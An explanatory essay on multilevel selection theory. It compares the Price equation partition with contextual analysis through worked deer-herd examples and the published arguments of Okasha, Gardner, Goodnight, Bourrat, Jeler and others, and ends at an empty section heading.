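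Adding a term b3·zZ to the regression fixes this. The fit becomes w = 5 − 2z + 5Z + 5zZ, and the effect of warning is −2 + 5Z, which correctly gives +2 in herd A and −1 in herd B. However, the change no longer divides into only two parts. The individual part is −0.50, the group part is +0.45, and the interaction contributes +0.85, which belongs to neither level alone.

The division also depends on where Z has its zero. The coefficient on z, −2, is the effect of warning in a herd with no warners, and Population 1 has no such herd. If we subtract the population mean, 0.5, from Z, the coefficient on z becomes +0.5, the effect of warning in a herd where half the deer warn. The individual part then changes from −0.50 to +0.125, although the deer are the same. When an interaction is strong, reporting the trait's effect in several kinds of group is therefore more informative than giving a single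 figure for individual selection.

### When own trait and group trait are hard to separate

An individual's trait and its group's mean are correlated whenever groups differ, because groups with a high mean contain mostly individuals with high trait values. Statisticians call this correlation between predictors collinearity. In Population 1 the correlation is 0.6, and its square, 0.36, is the R of Hamilton's rule. If every herd had the same share of warners, Z would not vary and b2 could not be estimated. If herd A were all warners and herd B all silent, z and Z would be equal for every deer, and only the sum b1 + b2 could be estimated.

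Bourrat illustrates the advantage of contextual analysis with groups in which everyone is the same height and fitness depends only on one's own height. But if everyone in each group is exactly the same height, the regression cannot separate individual and group effects. It needs some variation within groups, as in the less extreme version that Bourrat also mentions.

Between these extremes the estimates exist but may be imprecise. If the residuals are independent, the sampling variance of each slope is 1/(1 − R) times what it would be without the correlation. This factor is about 1.6 in Population 1, but it rises to 20 if 95% of the variance lies between groups. Altruism spreads most easily when most of the variance is between groups, which is also when its cost and benefit are hardest to measure.

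Collinearity also means that changing one individual's trait can change both slopes. Bourrat considers four individuals in two pairs, where each individual's fitness is its own trait value plus its pair's mean. For relative fitness, both slopes are 0.25. When Bourrat lowers one individual's trait from 2 to 1 without changing anyone's number of offspring, the individual slope falls to 0.15 and the group slope rises to 0.85. A population of four is an extreme case, and the altered population no longer follows the original fitness rule. But the example shows why the two slopes should be interpreted together.

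### Fitness recorded as survival or as a count

The derivation treats w as a number of offspring and fits a straight line to it, but field biologists often measure fitness in other ways. Philson and colleagues recorded whether each marmot survived the summer, whether it survived hibernation, whether a female weaned any young, and how many she weaned. A straight line fitted to a yes-or-no outcome can predict a survival probability below zero or above one, so researchers usually use logistic regression, in which the slopes are changes in the logarithm of the odds.

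Slopes from a logistic regression cannot go into the Price equation. With a logistic slope of 1, a one-unit increase in the trait raises a 50% chance of survival to 73%, but a 90% chance only to 96%. An effect that is constant on the logistic scale therefore varies from group to group on the scale of survival, much like an interaction. The usual models for counts have a similar problem, because the trait's effect multiplies the expected number of offspring instead of adding to it. One solution is to use logistic or count models for significance tests and an ordinary linear regression for the slopes that enter the equation. Another is to calculate from the fitted model how much a small change in the trait would alter each animal's expected fitness, then average the results to get an approximate slope.

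Neither solution converts survival into fitness. A marmot's social life might improve its chances of surviving the winter but reduce the number of young it weans, and the slopes for these two outcomes can't meaningfully be added because they have different units. To calculate the change in a trait, a biologist first has to combine survival and reproduction into one fitness value for each animal.

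## Two cases on which the methods disagree

George Williams contrasted a "herd of fleet deer" with a "fleet herd of deer". If each deer is fast because speed saved its ancestors from wolves, the whole herd will be good at escaping wolves too, but Williams called this a fortuitous group benefit. Okasha and Paternotte (2012) explain in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis* that a group adaptation has to have evolved because it benefits the group. Okasha describes a similar example, published by Elliott Sober in 1984, in which tall organisms leave more offspring than short ones whatever groups they live in, so groups with taller members are fitter on average. Sober concluded that differences in fitness between groups are not enough to show group selection.

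Sometimes groups differ in fitness only because they contain different individuals. Okasha later named such differences cross-level by-products, and only the Price equation counts them as selection between groups. The two methods also disagree about soft selection, in which every group leaves the same number of offspring and individuals compete only with their groupmates.

### Fast deer in Population 2

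In Population 2, z is 1 for a fast deer and 0 for a slow one. Eight of the ten deer in herd A are fast, as are two of the ten in herd B. Each deer leaves w = 5 + 4z fawns, so a fast deer leaves nine and a slow deer five, whichever herd it lives in. Herd A averages 8.2 fawns per deer and herd B 5.8, the same as in Population 1, where warners protected their herdmates, so the two populations cannot be distinguished from herd-level records alone.

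The between-group term of the Price equation depends only on those herd averages, so it is again 0.36. Within each herd, fast deer leave four more fawns than slow deer and the variance of the trait is 0.16, so the within-group term is 4 × 0.16 = 0.64. In contextual analysis, b2 is 0 because deer of the same speed leave the same number of fawns in either herd, while b1 is 4. The individual part is therefore 4 × 0.25 = 1.00 and the group part is zero. Both methods give a total of 1.00, and dividing by the mean fitness of 7 gives a rise of 0.143 in the share of fast deer. Counting the fawns confirms this, since 90 of the 140 are fast.

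The herds make no difference to how quickly speed spreads, which is a good reason to prefer the contextual result here. If the same twenty deer regrouped so that each herd had five fast members, each deer would have as many fawns as before, and 90 of the 140 fawns would still be fast. The Price partition, however, would change to 0 between herds and 1.00 within them.

By-products are also hard to avoid, because even randomly formed groups differ by chance. If a trait affects only its bearer and groups of size n form at random, the Price equation attributes about 1/n of the selection on that trait to the group level. In randomly formed herds of ten, about a tenth of the selection for speed, good teeth or healthy livers would count as selection between herds.

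### Selection between groups without group adaptation

Some defenders of the Price equation welcome this result. Gardner, in *More on the genetical theory of multilevel selection*, replies to Goodnight's criticism with the example of a population in which some groups happen to contain more sharp-sighted individuals than others. Part of the selection for good eyesight then takes place between groups, and Gardner thinks a theory of group selection should include it. Since Price defined selection among individuals as a covariance, it is natural to define selection among groups as the same covariance taken over groups. Biologists who want to separate social from nonsocial traits can use kin selection theory, which distinguishes a trait's effect on its bearer's reproduction from its effect on relatives' reproduction.

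On this view, the mistake is to infer group adaptation from group selection. *Capturing the superorganism* (Gardner and Grafen) defines group selection in terms of changes in gene frequency and group adaptation in terms of optimisation. It concludes that a group counts as an adapted unit only when there is no selection within it, either because its members are clones or because something stops them competing. In Population 2 the within-group term is 0.64, so speed is not a group adaptation by this standard, even though herd A outreproduced herd B. *Group Selection* (Gardner, 2017) describes group selection as ubiquitous and group adaptation as rare.

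This defence works for Population 2 but less well for uniform groups. In *A Philosopher Looks at the Units of Selection*, Sober (2008) imagines one group of only fast zebras and another of only slow ones, with the fast group less likely to die out. The Price equation attributes all the selection to the group level because the groups have no internal variation, even if each zebra survives purely by its own speed. If the members of each group are also clones, the groups meet Gardner and Grafen's standard for group adaptation. Okasha and Paternotte raise this objection using clonal groups of aphids that have no social behaviour. Williams would have called any success of such a group a fortuitous benefit.

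Contextual analysis can't settle the matter from the data, because it needs variation within groups. Okasha and Paternotte therefore ask what would happen if a few individuals changed. Suppose one zebra in the fast group became slow. If it then left fewer offspring than its groupmates, b1 would be positive, and the fast group's success would be a by-product of individual speed. If some mechanism kept reproduction equal within the group, the slow zebra would leave as many offspring as the rest, and b1 would be zero. Gardner thinks the distinction matters little, because when the interests of individuals and group coincide, one can describe good eyesight as an adaptation of either, and no observation would favour one description over the other.

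Gardner and Grafen took their result to support the Price equation, because group adaptation requires the equation's within-group term to be zero. Okasha and Paternotte show that the requirement can be stated equally well in terms of b1. If the members of some group differ in fitness, one can always define a trait that marks the fitter ones, and that trait has both a positive within-group covariance with fitness and a positive b1. Both quantities can therefore be zero for every trait that varies within groups only if groupmates never differ in fitness. The link to group adaptation is thus no reason to prefer either method.

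Sober and David Sloan Wilson keep the Price equation but change what counts as a group. In their account, an individual's group consists of those whose traits affect its fitness. Population 2 then has no groups with respect to speed, so there is no selection between groups. As Okasha notes, this brings the two methods into agreement on by-products. But it also lets a very small effect of the herd on fitness change the result abruptly. Suppose a deer would leave 0.01 more fawns in an all-fast herd than in an all-slow one. The herds would now qualify as groups, and the between-group term would go from zero to 0.361. The group part in contextual analysis would rise only to 0.0009. *Some Criticism of the Contextual Approach, and a Few Proposals* (2015) also argues that, in a whole family of cases, Sober and Wilson's version gives the wrong answer about whether group selection is happening.

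### Herds that all leave the same number of fawns

In Population 3, z is 1 for a large deer and 0 for a small one. Each herd has its own pasture, with enough grass for 70 fawns, and large deer push small ones aside to get more of the grass. A deer leaves w = 7 + 4(z − Z) fawns on average, so its number of fawns depends on its size relative to the rest of its herd.

| Population 3 | Herd A | Herd B |
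|---|---|---|
| Large deer | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Fawns per large deer | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| Fawns per small deer | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Fawns per deer | 7 | 7 |
| Large deer among the fawns | 62.4 of 70 | 20.4 of 70 |

This is soft selection. Wade distinguishes it from hard selection by where population size is limited. Under soft selection each group has its own limit, so its members' traits do not change how much it contributes to the next generation, whereas under hard selection the limit applies to the whole population and productive groups contribute more. Selection in Populations 1 and 2 is hard by this definition. Goodnight uses "hard selection" more narrowly, for cases like Population 2 in which only an individual's own trait affects its fitness.

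Because both herds average seven fawns per deer, the between-group term of the Price equation is zero. The within-group term is 4 × 0.16 = 0.64, as in Population 2. In contextual analysis, b1 is 4 because a large deer leaves four more fawns than a small one in the same herd. But a deer of either size leaves 2.4 fewer fawns in herd A than in herd B. Dividing −2.4 by the herds' difference of 0.6 in Z gives b2 = −4. The individual part is therefore 4 × 0.25 = 1.00, and the group part is −4 × 0.09 = −0.36.

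The contextual effect is negative because each herd's output is fixed. A herd's mean fitness is a + (b1 + b2)Z, which is the same for every Z only if b2 = −b1. So whenever size helps a deer within its herd, large herdmates must harm it by exactly as much. A biologist who knows b1 and that the herds have equal output learns nothing new from estimating b2.

The effect also slows the spread of large size. Within either herd, a large deer leaves four more fawns than a small one, but across the whole population large deer average only 2.56 more (8.28 against 5.72). Most large deer live in herd A, where they compete mainly with one another.

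Okasha gives a less tidy example, with fifty organisms in five groups. Each group leaves twenty offspring, and the advantage of being large varies from group to group. Large organisms rise from 50% to 71% of the population. The Price partition gives 0 for selection between groups and 0.21 for selection within them, while contextual analysis gives +0.35 at the individual level and −0.14 at the group level. The straight-line model no longer fits exactly, but b2 is still equal and opposite to b1.

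Something similar happens in wild jewelweed, which bears some flowers that stay closed and pollinate themselves. In the field study that Goodnight describes, larger plants produced more of these flowers, but plants with larger neighbours produced fewer, and the two effects were roughly equal. Goodnight relates this to a pattern in agriculture, where many plants yield about the same per hectare over a wide range of planting densities.

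| | Price: within | Price: between | Contextual: individual | Contextual: group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 (warning) | −0.16 | +0.36 | −0.25 | +0.45 | 0.20 |
| Population 2 (speed) | +0.64 | +0.36 | +1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Population 3 (size) | +0.64 | 0 | +1.00 | −0.36 | 0.64 |

The last two rows show where the methods agree. The fitness rules of Populations 2 and 3 differ only because each herd in Population 3 has a fixed output. This lowers the total by 0.36, and both methods subtract the whole reduction from the group part. The methods differ in when they count group selection as zero: the Price equation does so when groups with different traits do equally well, and contextual analysis does so when an individual would do equally well in any group.

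### Whether soft selection includes group selection

Richard Lewontin argued in 1970 that selection at any level requires differences in fitness at that level, and most biologists accept this. The herds in Population 3 do not differ in fitness, so they do not meet this requirement. Wade concludes that group selection cannot occur under soft selection, even when an individual's fitness depends on the make-up of its group. Okasha notes, however, that Wade's later work is more sympathetic to contextual analysis.

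The sign of the group part makes the contextual result harder to accept. A group part of −0.36 would mean that selection among herds favours small deer, yet a herd of small deer leaves no more fawns than a herd of large ones. Gardner gives the example of a population in which every group stays at a fixed size and some individuals have defective livers. An individual with a defective liver does better if its groupmates have defective livers too, so contextual analysis implies that group selection favours defective livers, even though they don't benefit the group. Gardner argues that the method measures something worth knowing, how individuals adapt to the groups they live in, but that this isn't group selection.

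The group part may also not describe a group effect. If a deer's size matters relative to its herdmates, it makes sense to centre the trait on the herd's mean, and the slope on Z is then zero. Contextual analysis gives −0.36 only because it treats a deer's absolute size as its individual trait and assigns the comparison with its herdmates to the group.

On the other hand, a deer's herd affects how many fawns it can expect. A large deer that moved from herd A to herd B could expect about two more. Unlike in Population 2, how the deer are grouped also affects the outcome for the population. If both herds in Population 3 had five large deer, the total would rise from 0.64 to 1.00. If all the large deer lived in one herd and all the small deer in the other, large size would not spread at all. The group part of contextual analysis measures this influence, whereas the between-group term of the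 Price equation stays at zero throughout.

Goodnight sees two opposing forces in soft selection. Individual selection favours large deer and would make herd A more productive, but group selection cancels that increase, so the herds are equally productive. *Generalizing Contextual Analysis* (Bourrat 2016) makes a related criticism of the Price equation. A between-group term of zero could mean that nothing is happening at the group level, or that a by-product of individual selection and a direct effect of the group cancel out. In Population 3, the by-product is +0.36 and the direct effect is −0.36. A biologist who subtracts the by-product in Population 2 therefore needs a reason not to subtract it in Population 3.

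Okasha's 2004 article sided with contextual analysis for much the same reason. If an association between group trait and fitness can be a side effect of individual traits, the individual traits should be held constant in every case. Okasha also argued that Lewontin's principle is ambiguous. It certainly holds for MLS2, where a group's fitness is the number of new groups it founds, but whether it holds for MLS1 is the question in dispute. Okasha added that Sober and Wilson's definition of a group also supports contextual analysis. If groups matter because individuals affect one another's fitness, it is odd to ignore such an effect whenever group averages are equal.

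Two years later, in *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, Okasha took the opposite view of soft selection. According to Bourrat, he still preferred contextual analysis in general but held that the Price equation gives the intuitively correct answer in this case, because groups that do not differ in fitness cannot be under selection, however group fitness is measured.

One of Okasha's examples concerns genes that get into more than their share of an animal's sperm or eggs. An animal usually carries two copies of each gene and passes each copy to half its offspring. We can treat each animal as a group of two gene copies and suppose that a quarter of the animals are AA, half are AB and a quarter are BB. All leave the same number of offspring, but A gets into three quarters of the sperm and eggs of AB animals, so the share of A in the population rises from 50% to 62.5%. With z = 1 for A, the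 relative number of copies that each gene copy leaves is 1 + (z − Z), the same form as the rule for Population 3. The Price equation gives 0.125 within animals and nothing between them. Contextual analysis gives +0.25 for the genes and −0.125 for the animals, which implies selection among animals even though they all leave the same number of offspring.

Bourrat replies that a pair of gene copies is a genotype, and that selection among genotypes need not be selection among organisms. This avoids the conclusion about animals, but the same puzzle arises for the three genotypes because they also have equal fitness.

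Bourrat nevertheless rejects contextual analysis for soft selection, on different grounds. In an example with three types of individual, two groups have the same average trait but different mixtures of types. The fittest type leaves four offspring in one group and five in the other, while the least fit leaves two and one. The regression cannot explain these differences because it contains only an individual's own trait and its group's average, and both are the same for individuals of the same type in either group. Bourrat argues that a correct account of causes must give the same effect whenever the causes are the same.

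As a remedy, Bourrat borrows a hierarchical model from the social sciences and adds a third factor that varies between groups. This could be how much the members differ from one another, or something external such as the food supply. In the version Bourrat works out, the factor changes only the regression's intercept, a, which then differs between groups. That version cannot explain Bourrat's own example, because a higher intercept raises the expected fitness of every type by the same amount. In the example, the fittest type does better in the second group and the least fit does worse. The slope has to vary too, since the two types differ by two offspring in one group and four in the other. Bourrat mentions a model with varying slopes but says the choice makes no difference to the argument.

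The objection also does not apply to every case of soft selection. Population 3 has only two types of deer, so the average size of the deer in a herd determines the herd's composition, and the regression predicts each deer's expected number of fawns exactly. The third factor would have nothing left to explain, and contextual analysis would still give a group part of −0.36 even though the herds do equally well.

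## Arguments over which decomposition is correct

Because the Price partition has trouble with by-products and contextual analysis has trouble with soft selection, cases alone have not settled which method to use. Biologists and philosophers have therefore looked for more general reasons to prefer one, starting with what "selection" ought to mean.

### Gardner's definition and Goodnight's objections

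Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, treats Price's covariance as having four elements to specify: the units selected, the population in which they compete, their trait, and the measure of their success. In ordinary natural selection, the units are organisms. If the units are instead groups, with their mean traits and mean fitnesses, the covariance becomes the between-group term of the Price equation. Contextual analysis keeps the individual as the unit and estimates how its group affects its fitness. Gardner argues that only the Price partition measures group selection, because only the Price partition assigns fitness to the group itself.

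This is hard to fault as an argument about words, but the by-product in Population 2 fits the definition and does not explain why speed spreads. Gardner does not always insist on this definition either. A glossary in Gardner (2017) defines between-group selection in both ways, one for each method. Field studies are also divided, with some counting the groups that grow or die out and others, including the jewelweed study, measuring how an individual's group affects its fitness.

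In his critique of the 2015 article, Charles Goodnight repeated the familiar complaint about nonsocial traits and also objected to Gardner's concept of a trait. Gardner uses the breeding value, the part of a trait that a regression predicts from an individual's genes. A bull has a breeding value for milk yield, although only his daughters give milk. Similarly, one can average the members' breeding values for a trait that only a group can have, such as its sex ratio. Goodnight objected that a gene's average effect depends on the other genes around it and on conditions such as climate, so the same genes may give a different breeding value a generation later. Gardner agrees, but assigns such changes to the transmission term because they are not selection.

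Gardner and Goodnight also disagree about whether cancer involves selection among the cells of a body. Gardner measures success by reproductive value, an individual's expected share of the genes in the distant future. Tumour cells multiply faster than their neighbours but normally die with the animal, so their reproductive value is zero and Gardner sees no such selection. The facial cancer of Tasmanian devils is an exception, because it spreads by biting and can outlive its host. Goodnight holds that multiplying and passing on their traits is enough for tumour cells to be under selection. The dispute is about how far ahead to count descendants, and it would remain even if everyone used the same partition.

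Gardner discovered the most serious difficulty for his own position. Members of a group often differ in sex, age or caste, and an allele can become more common only because its bearers happened to be in a class that contributes more to future generations. To separate this effect from selection, Gardner calculates a separate covariance for each class and weights it by the class's reproductive value. He is then no longer comparing whole groups. Suppose a parasitic wasp lays one male and one female egg in a caterpillar, where brother and sister compete for food. They are plainly a social group, but the calculation compares males with males and females with females, so each "group" has only one member. Whole groups become the units of selection again only in special cases, such as when all the members are clones.

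Goodnight offered a contextual analysis of the wasps instead. Gardner replied that this analysis required inverting matrices that have no inverse, the equivalent of dividing by zero, and that it used the wrong system of inheritance for wasps. Gardner acknowledges that an existing formula might correct the inheritance problem. The problem with the Price partition is harder to fix because it follows from the definition. It affects the social insects, whose colonies are the usual examples of highly integrated groups.

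### Genes as members of a group

One of Okasha's objections to contextual analysis in 2004 was that it works badly when the "groups" are animals and their members are gene copies. Thies and Watson retell an example from Okasha's later book. An animal with two A genes produces four sperm or eggs, an animal with two B genes produces two, and a mixed animal produces three, two of which carry A. Each A gene therefore leaves two copies and each B gene leaves one, whatever its partner.

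With z = 1 for A, the rule is w = 1 + z, the same kind of rule as for speed in Population 2. Contextual analysis again gives a group part of zero, although AA animals leave twice as many sperm or eggs as BB animals. If a quarter of the animals are AA, half AB and a quarter BB, the Price partition gives 0.125 between animals and 0.125 within them. The Price partition fits the biology much better, since the animals differ in fertility and A also ends up in more than half of the sperm or eggs of AB animals.

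The fitness rule therefore can't decide which method is right, because it favours contextual analysis for deer and the Price partition for genes. The difference lies in what we know about how the numbers came about in each case. Okasha and Otsuka reach the related conclusion in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that the terms of the Price equation describe causes only if one adds assumptions about the causal structure.

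### Fact, convention or two different questions

In 2011 Elliott Sober asked whether the division of selection between levels is a matter of fact or convention. If the parts are meant to correspond to real causes, two methods that give different parts cannot both be correct, a point for which Thies and Watson cite Sober. A conventionalist could reply that 0.36 and 0.45, the two group parts for Population 1, are like a distance in miles and in kilometres, since either can be calculated from the other once b1 and the variances are known. The comparison works less well for Population 3, where the group part is zero by one method and −0.36 by the other, because a distance that is zero in miles is also zero in kilometres.

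Some philosophers would use the Price approach for MLS2 and contextual analysis for MLS1. A covariance taken over groups is the obvious measure for MLS2, which counts new groups. But Hamilton used the multilevel Price equation to divide up the change in an individual trait, and this proposal would rule out that use. It also requires a sharp distinction between MLS1 and MLS2, which Gardner denies. Suppose two groups each leave twelve offspring, one as four groups of three and the other as three groups of four. They are equally fit if we count individuals, but the first is fitter if we count groups. Gardner would instead weight each offspring by its reproductive value, which may depend on the size of the group it lives in. The total is then the same whether these values are added by individual or by group. However, few field biologists could measure reproductive value, because it is a contribution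 to the distant future.

Another suggestion is that some cases have no determinate answer, which is convincing when individual and group effects interact. In the version of Population 1 where warning is beneficial only if many deer warn, +0.85 of the change came from the combination of the two. That amount can't be divided between the individual and the herd, just as a field's area can't be divided between its length and its width. But the two methods also disagree about the original Populations 1 to 3, which contain no interactions.

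Jeler (2020), in *Explanatory goals and explanatory means in multilevel selection theory*, thinks participants in the debate have confused what they want to explain with what explains it. Biologists use "MLS1" both for a goal, explaining why a trait spreads among individuals, and for a kind of group selection that might be part of the explanation. Jeler argues that neither method has a definition of group selection built into it, so a method's success with a particular case is no reason to adopt a definition. On this view, one may say that group selection on speed took place in Population 2, because herd A left more fawns than herd B as a result of its speed. This group selection explains the difference between the herds but not why speed spread, so contextual analysis rightly leaves it out when the goal is to explain the spread.

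Jeler also describes a case that suits the Price partition. Predators attack dense groups less often than sparse ones, and every attack kills two small animals and one large one. A group's total losses depend only on its density, although more small animals die than large ones. A regression of survival on an animal's size and its group's density gives size a positive slope, which wrongly implies that a group loses fewer animals if it has more large members. Jeler prefers the Price partition when the mix of members affects a group's total output only through some other group trait, or not at all.

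This advice is more useful than a general verdict, but to follow it, a biologist must already know how the mix of members affects output, which is often what they hoped to learn. Jeler also doubts that the group part of contextual analysis should be called selection. If most large deer live among other large deer, large and small deer face different surroundings on average, and one could describe the result as selection among individuals in different environments.

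### Whether selection at two levels can be independent

Biologists often say that selection at one level opposes selection at another, as when selection acts against warning within herds but favors it between them. Bourrat asks how this is possible if a group is nothing but its members. Philosophers say that a group's properties supervene on its members' properties, meaning that the members' properties determine the group's. For example, a herd's mean speed can't change unless the speed of some deer changes.

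Okasha had answered that a group's fitness must depend on something about its members, but not necessarily on their fitness. Bourrat replies that fitness is a matter of long-run success. If groups cannot grow beyond a certain size, a type of individual can take over the population only by filling more and more groups, so its groups can't be dying out meanwhile. Complete independence between the levels is then impossible. (Species may be an exception, as nothing limits how many members a species can have.)

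Bourrat therefore proposes a weaker requirement, that one could change the strength of selection at one level without changing it at the other. Bourrat tests this by altering one individual's trait but not its number of offspring, as if a moth became paler without becoming easier for predators to find. In the example, one pair of individuals has traits 1 and 2, another has traits 2 and 3, and each individual leaves as many offspring as its trait value. Bourrat divides these offspring numbers by the population mean to get relative fitness, which gives a slope of pair fitness on pair trait of 0.5. If the lower trait in the second pair is then reduced from 2 to 1, with offspring numbers unchanged, the slope within that pair falls from 0.5 to 0.25, as intended, but the slope between pairs rises from 0.5 to 1.

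Contextual analysis also fails, because the same alteration moved its group slope from 0.25 to 0.85 in the earlier collinearity example. Using the partner's trait instead of the pair's mean doesn't help, because that slope still moves from 0.125 to 0.425. Altering two partners in opposite directions could leave the pair's mean unchanged, but Bourrat thinks a sound method should work for even the smallest possible change, which is a change to one individual.

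These jumps exaggerate the effect on evolution, because the alteration also makes the two pairs more alike. In the Price partition, the between-pair slope doubles but the between-pair part of the change halves, from 0.125 to 0.0625. The group part in contextual analysis falls only from 0.063 to 0.053.

It is also doubtful that the test is fair. If fitness is an individual's trait plus its pair's mean, lowering the trait from 2 to 1 should lower that individual's output from 4.5 to 3 and its partner's from 5.5 to 5. Both contextual slopes, measured in absolute numbers of offspring, then stay at 1. Bourrat deliberately holds output fixed, because changing the strength of selection means changing how fitness varies with the trait. But one can change that relationship for the whole population instead of making a single individual an exception to it.

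If wolves learn to chase deer that snort, so that a deer that warns in Population 1 loses two fawns instead of one, b1 in contextual analysis changes from −1 to −2 and b2 stays at 5, while the herd slope in the Price partition falls from 4 to 3. If size becomes twice as important in Population 3, with each herd still limited to 70 fawns, the herd slope in the Price partition stays at zero, while b2 changes from −4 to −8. Each method keeps the levels separate in one population and mixes them in the other. Independence between levels is a reasonable requirement, but whether a method meets it depends on how the animals affect one another.

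### Measuring individuals away from their groups

Bourrat instead proposes measuring each individual's trait in isolation. The individual's trait value in the group, z, is then the sum of α, its value when alone, and γ, the change due to being in the group. Woodlice, for example, resist drying out better in a cluster than alone. The covariance between fitness and the trait is therefore Cov(w, α) + Cov(w, γ). Bourrat attributes the first term to the individual and the second to the group.

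Suppose that having a partner adds 0.5 to each trait in the first pair and 1 to each in the second. If fitness is again proportional to the trait, the slope of relative fitness is 0.6 on α and 1 on γ. Lowering one individual's α by 1 halves the slope on α to 0.3 and leaves the slope on γ at 1, so the method passes the test.

The slope of fitness on γ could hardly have failed the test, because the test changes neither fitness nor γ. But this slope includes part of the effect of α, since individuals with a high γ in the example tend to have a high α too. Heisler and Damuth wanted to remove this weakness by using partial regression. A regression of fitness on both α and γ fails the test, because its slopes change from 0.5 for each to 0.3 for α and 1 for γ.

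Another problem arises when a group changes its members' fitness but not their traits. In Population 1, herd membership does not affect whether a deer warns, so γ is zero. The whole change of +0.20 would then count as individual selection, even though warning spreads only because warners mostly live with other warners.

Bourrat also describes a version that divides fitness instead, into the offspring an individual would have if it lived alone and the remainder due to its group. This version suits the deer better. If a lone warner would still lose one fawn by snorting and gain back half a fawn from its own alarm, the individual part is −0.125 and the group part is +0.325. But this version fails Bourrat's test. Raising the number of offspring one individual would have alone also raises the population's mean fitness, which lowers the group slope from 0.125 to 0.111. The failure comes only from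 dividing by that mean, since the slope in absolute numbers of offspring would have stayed at 0.25.

Bourrat concludes that it is better to separate the levels in traits than in fitness, because traits cause fitness. The example of the warning deer supports the opposite conclusion. Bourrat also acknowledges that isolation can be hard to define. A deer from Population 3, measured alone, might have a whole herd's pasture to itself, and its output would then be a poor guide to how it does among competitors.

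### Choosing between the methods by experiment

Thies and Watson complain in the 2021 version of their paper that multilevel selection theory lacks a consistent measure, and they propose a way to choose between the two existing ones. They treat each method as a claim about how fitness arises. In contextual analysis, a trait helps or harms its bearer by the same amount in any group. In the Price partition, a trait helps its bearer compete with groupmates, so its effect depends on how the bearer compares with them. Speed in Population 2 fits the contextual description, and size in Population 3 fits the Price description. Using the method that matches the mechanism gives a group part of zero in both populations, which is what most biologists would expect.

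Thies and Watson propose an experiment for cases where the mechanism is unknown, and illustrate it with water striders. Aggressive males mate more, but females leave pools where the males are aggressive, which harms every male there. Suppose researchers stopped the females from leaving. If a male's success then depended only on his own aggression, contextual analysis would be the right method. If it still depended on the other males in his pool, presumably because they were competing for the same females, the Price partition would be the right method. Thies and Watson think the second outcome may be more likely, although the original study used contextual analysis.

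The proposal shows that the choice can depend on evidence, but it does not supply a consistent measure. A biologist comparing several species might have to use a different formula for each, and the resulting figures for group selection would not mean the same thing. Thies and Watson also assume that individual and group effects are additive. They accept that the experiment may be impractical for some animals and that neither method may fit, for example if competition is partly within pools and partly across them. The experiment can show only whether a male's rivals affect his success. Thies and Watson classify that effect as individual selection, but Goodnight would classify it as group selection because he counts soft selection as involving the group.

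## What regression cannot show about causes

Thies and Watson assume that a group's make-up affects its members' fitness, and ask how. Records of traits and offspring may not justify even that assumption. In Population 4, herd A again has eight warners and herd B two, but the wolves attack from so close that a snort comes too late to help anyone. Snorting still leaves a deer with one fewer fawn. Herd A does better only because its valley has richer grass, which gives each of its deer three extra fawns. A deer therefore has w = 6 − z fawns, plus 3 if it lives in herd A.

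In Population 4, warners leave eight fawns in herd A and five in herd B, while silent deer leave nine in herd A and six in herd B. These figures are the same as in Population 1, so both methods give the same results, including a b2 of 5. But in Population 4, a deer in herd A would be no worse off if all its herdmates stopped warning.

The grass is a confounder, a cause of fitness that varies along with the group trait. Studying more herds doesn't necessarily help. Suppose half the herds in a large survey have eight warners in ten and half have two, and that 80% of the herds with many warners have good grass but only 20% of the others do. A regression that leaves out the grass will then give a b2 of about 3, and a larger survey will only make that wrong figure more precise. Adding grass quality to the regression brings b2 down to zero, but the biologist can do this only if it was measured.

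Confounding can also hide a real effect. Suppose herd A in Population 1, where warning works, lived on grass so poor that each deer lost three fawns. Warners would then leave five fawns and silent deer six in both herds, and b2 would be zero. Okasha described a non-zero b2 as necessary but not sufficient for group selection on the contextual view, but because of confounders it isn't strictly necessary either.

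The cause matters for predicting what happens next. Suppose the deer form new herds, again one with eight warners and one with two, and chance decides which herd gets the valley. In Population 1, w̄Δz̄ is again +0.20, since the grass makes no difference there. In Population 4, it is +0.20 if the herd with more warners gets the valley and −0.70 if the other herd does. The average is −0.25, which reflects only the fitness that warners lose by warning.

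### Screening off

Philosophers tried to infer causes from probabilities well before anyone drew causal graphs of group selection. In *The Levels of Selection*, Brandon (1982) argued that the controversy over units of selection contained a second question, about the level at which selection acts. To answer it, Brandon borrowed the concept of screening off from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. One variable screens off another if, once we know the first, learning the second no longer changes expected fitness, but learning the first still changes it when we already know the second. An animal's physical traits, for example, screen off its genes. A deer with a broken leg is as easy to catch as any other lame deer, even if it has genes for speed.

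In Population 2, a deer's own speed screens off its herd. A fast deer can expect nine fawns in either herd, so knowing its herd as well doesn't improve the prediction, but if only the herd is known to be A, learning the deer's speed does. Screening off therefore gives the same result as contextual analysis, that selection acts on individuals. In Population 1, neither warning nor herd screens off the other. A warner may leave eight fawns or five, depending on its herd, and a deer in herd A may leave eight or nine, depending on whether it warns. One could conclude that selection acts at both levels, but the same reasoning applies to Population 3, so the dispute about soft selection would remain.

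The result also depends on whether one wants to predict the success of a deer or of its herd. Herd A in Population 2 leaves 82 fawns whichever eight of its ten deer are fast. The herd's mean speed therefore screens off the speed of any one member from the herd's output, although speed helps only the deer that has it.

Elliott Sober devised a toy that illustrates another difficulty. It contains small grey marbles and large white ones, and a divider with holes that only the small marbles fit through. After enough shaking, the grey marbles are all on one side. Sober would say that there has been selection *of* grey marbles but selection *for* small size. *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection* (Krupp 2024) adds an engineer who chose the size and colour of the marbles. Size screens off both colour and the engineer, because a small marble would fall through whatever its colour and whoever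 had made it. Screening off therefore does not distinguish a remote cause of the sorting, such as the engineer's choice, from a by-product, such as colour.

Krupp does not see this as a problem, since selection acts on the direct causes of fitness and not on whatever produced them. A thermostat likewise responds to the temperature at its sensor, whatever the source of the heat. Brandon further suggests that an event which screens off an earlier one is the better explanation. This is harder to accept, because we can't explain why the toy sorts marbles by colour without mentioning the engineer.

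Sober criticised Brandon's use of screening-off in *Screening-Off and the Units of Selection* (1992), and Brandon, Antonovics and colleagues (1994) replied in *Sober on Brandon on screening-off and the levels of selection*. A year later, *Screening-off and The Levels of Selection* (1995) judged Brandon's attempt suggestive but unsuccessful and proposed a revision. But no test based only on these probabilities could distinguish Populations 1 and 4. With just two herds, anyone who knows how many warners a herd has also knows which grass it eats, so neither fact adds anything to the other.

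### Drawing the causes of fitness

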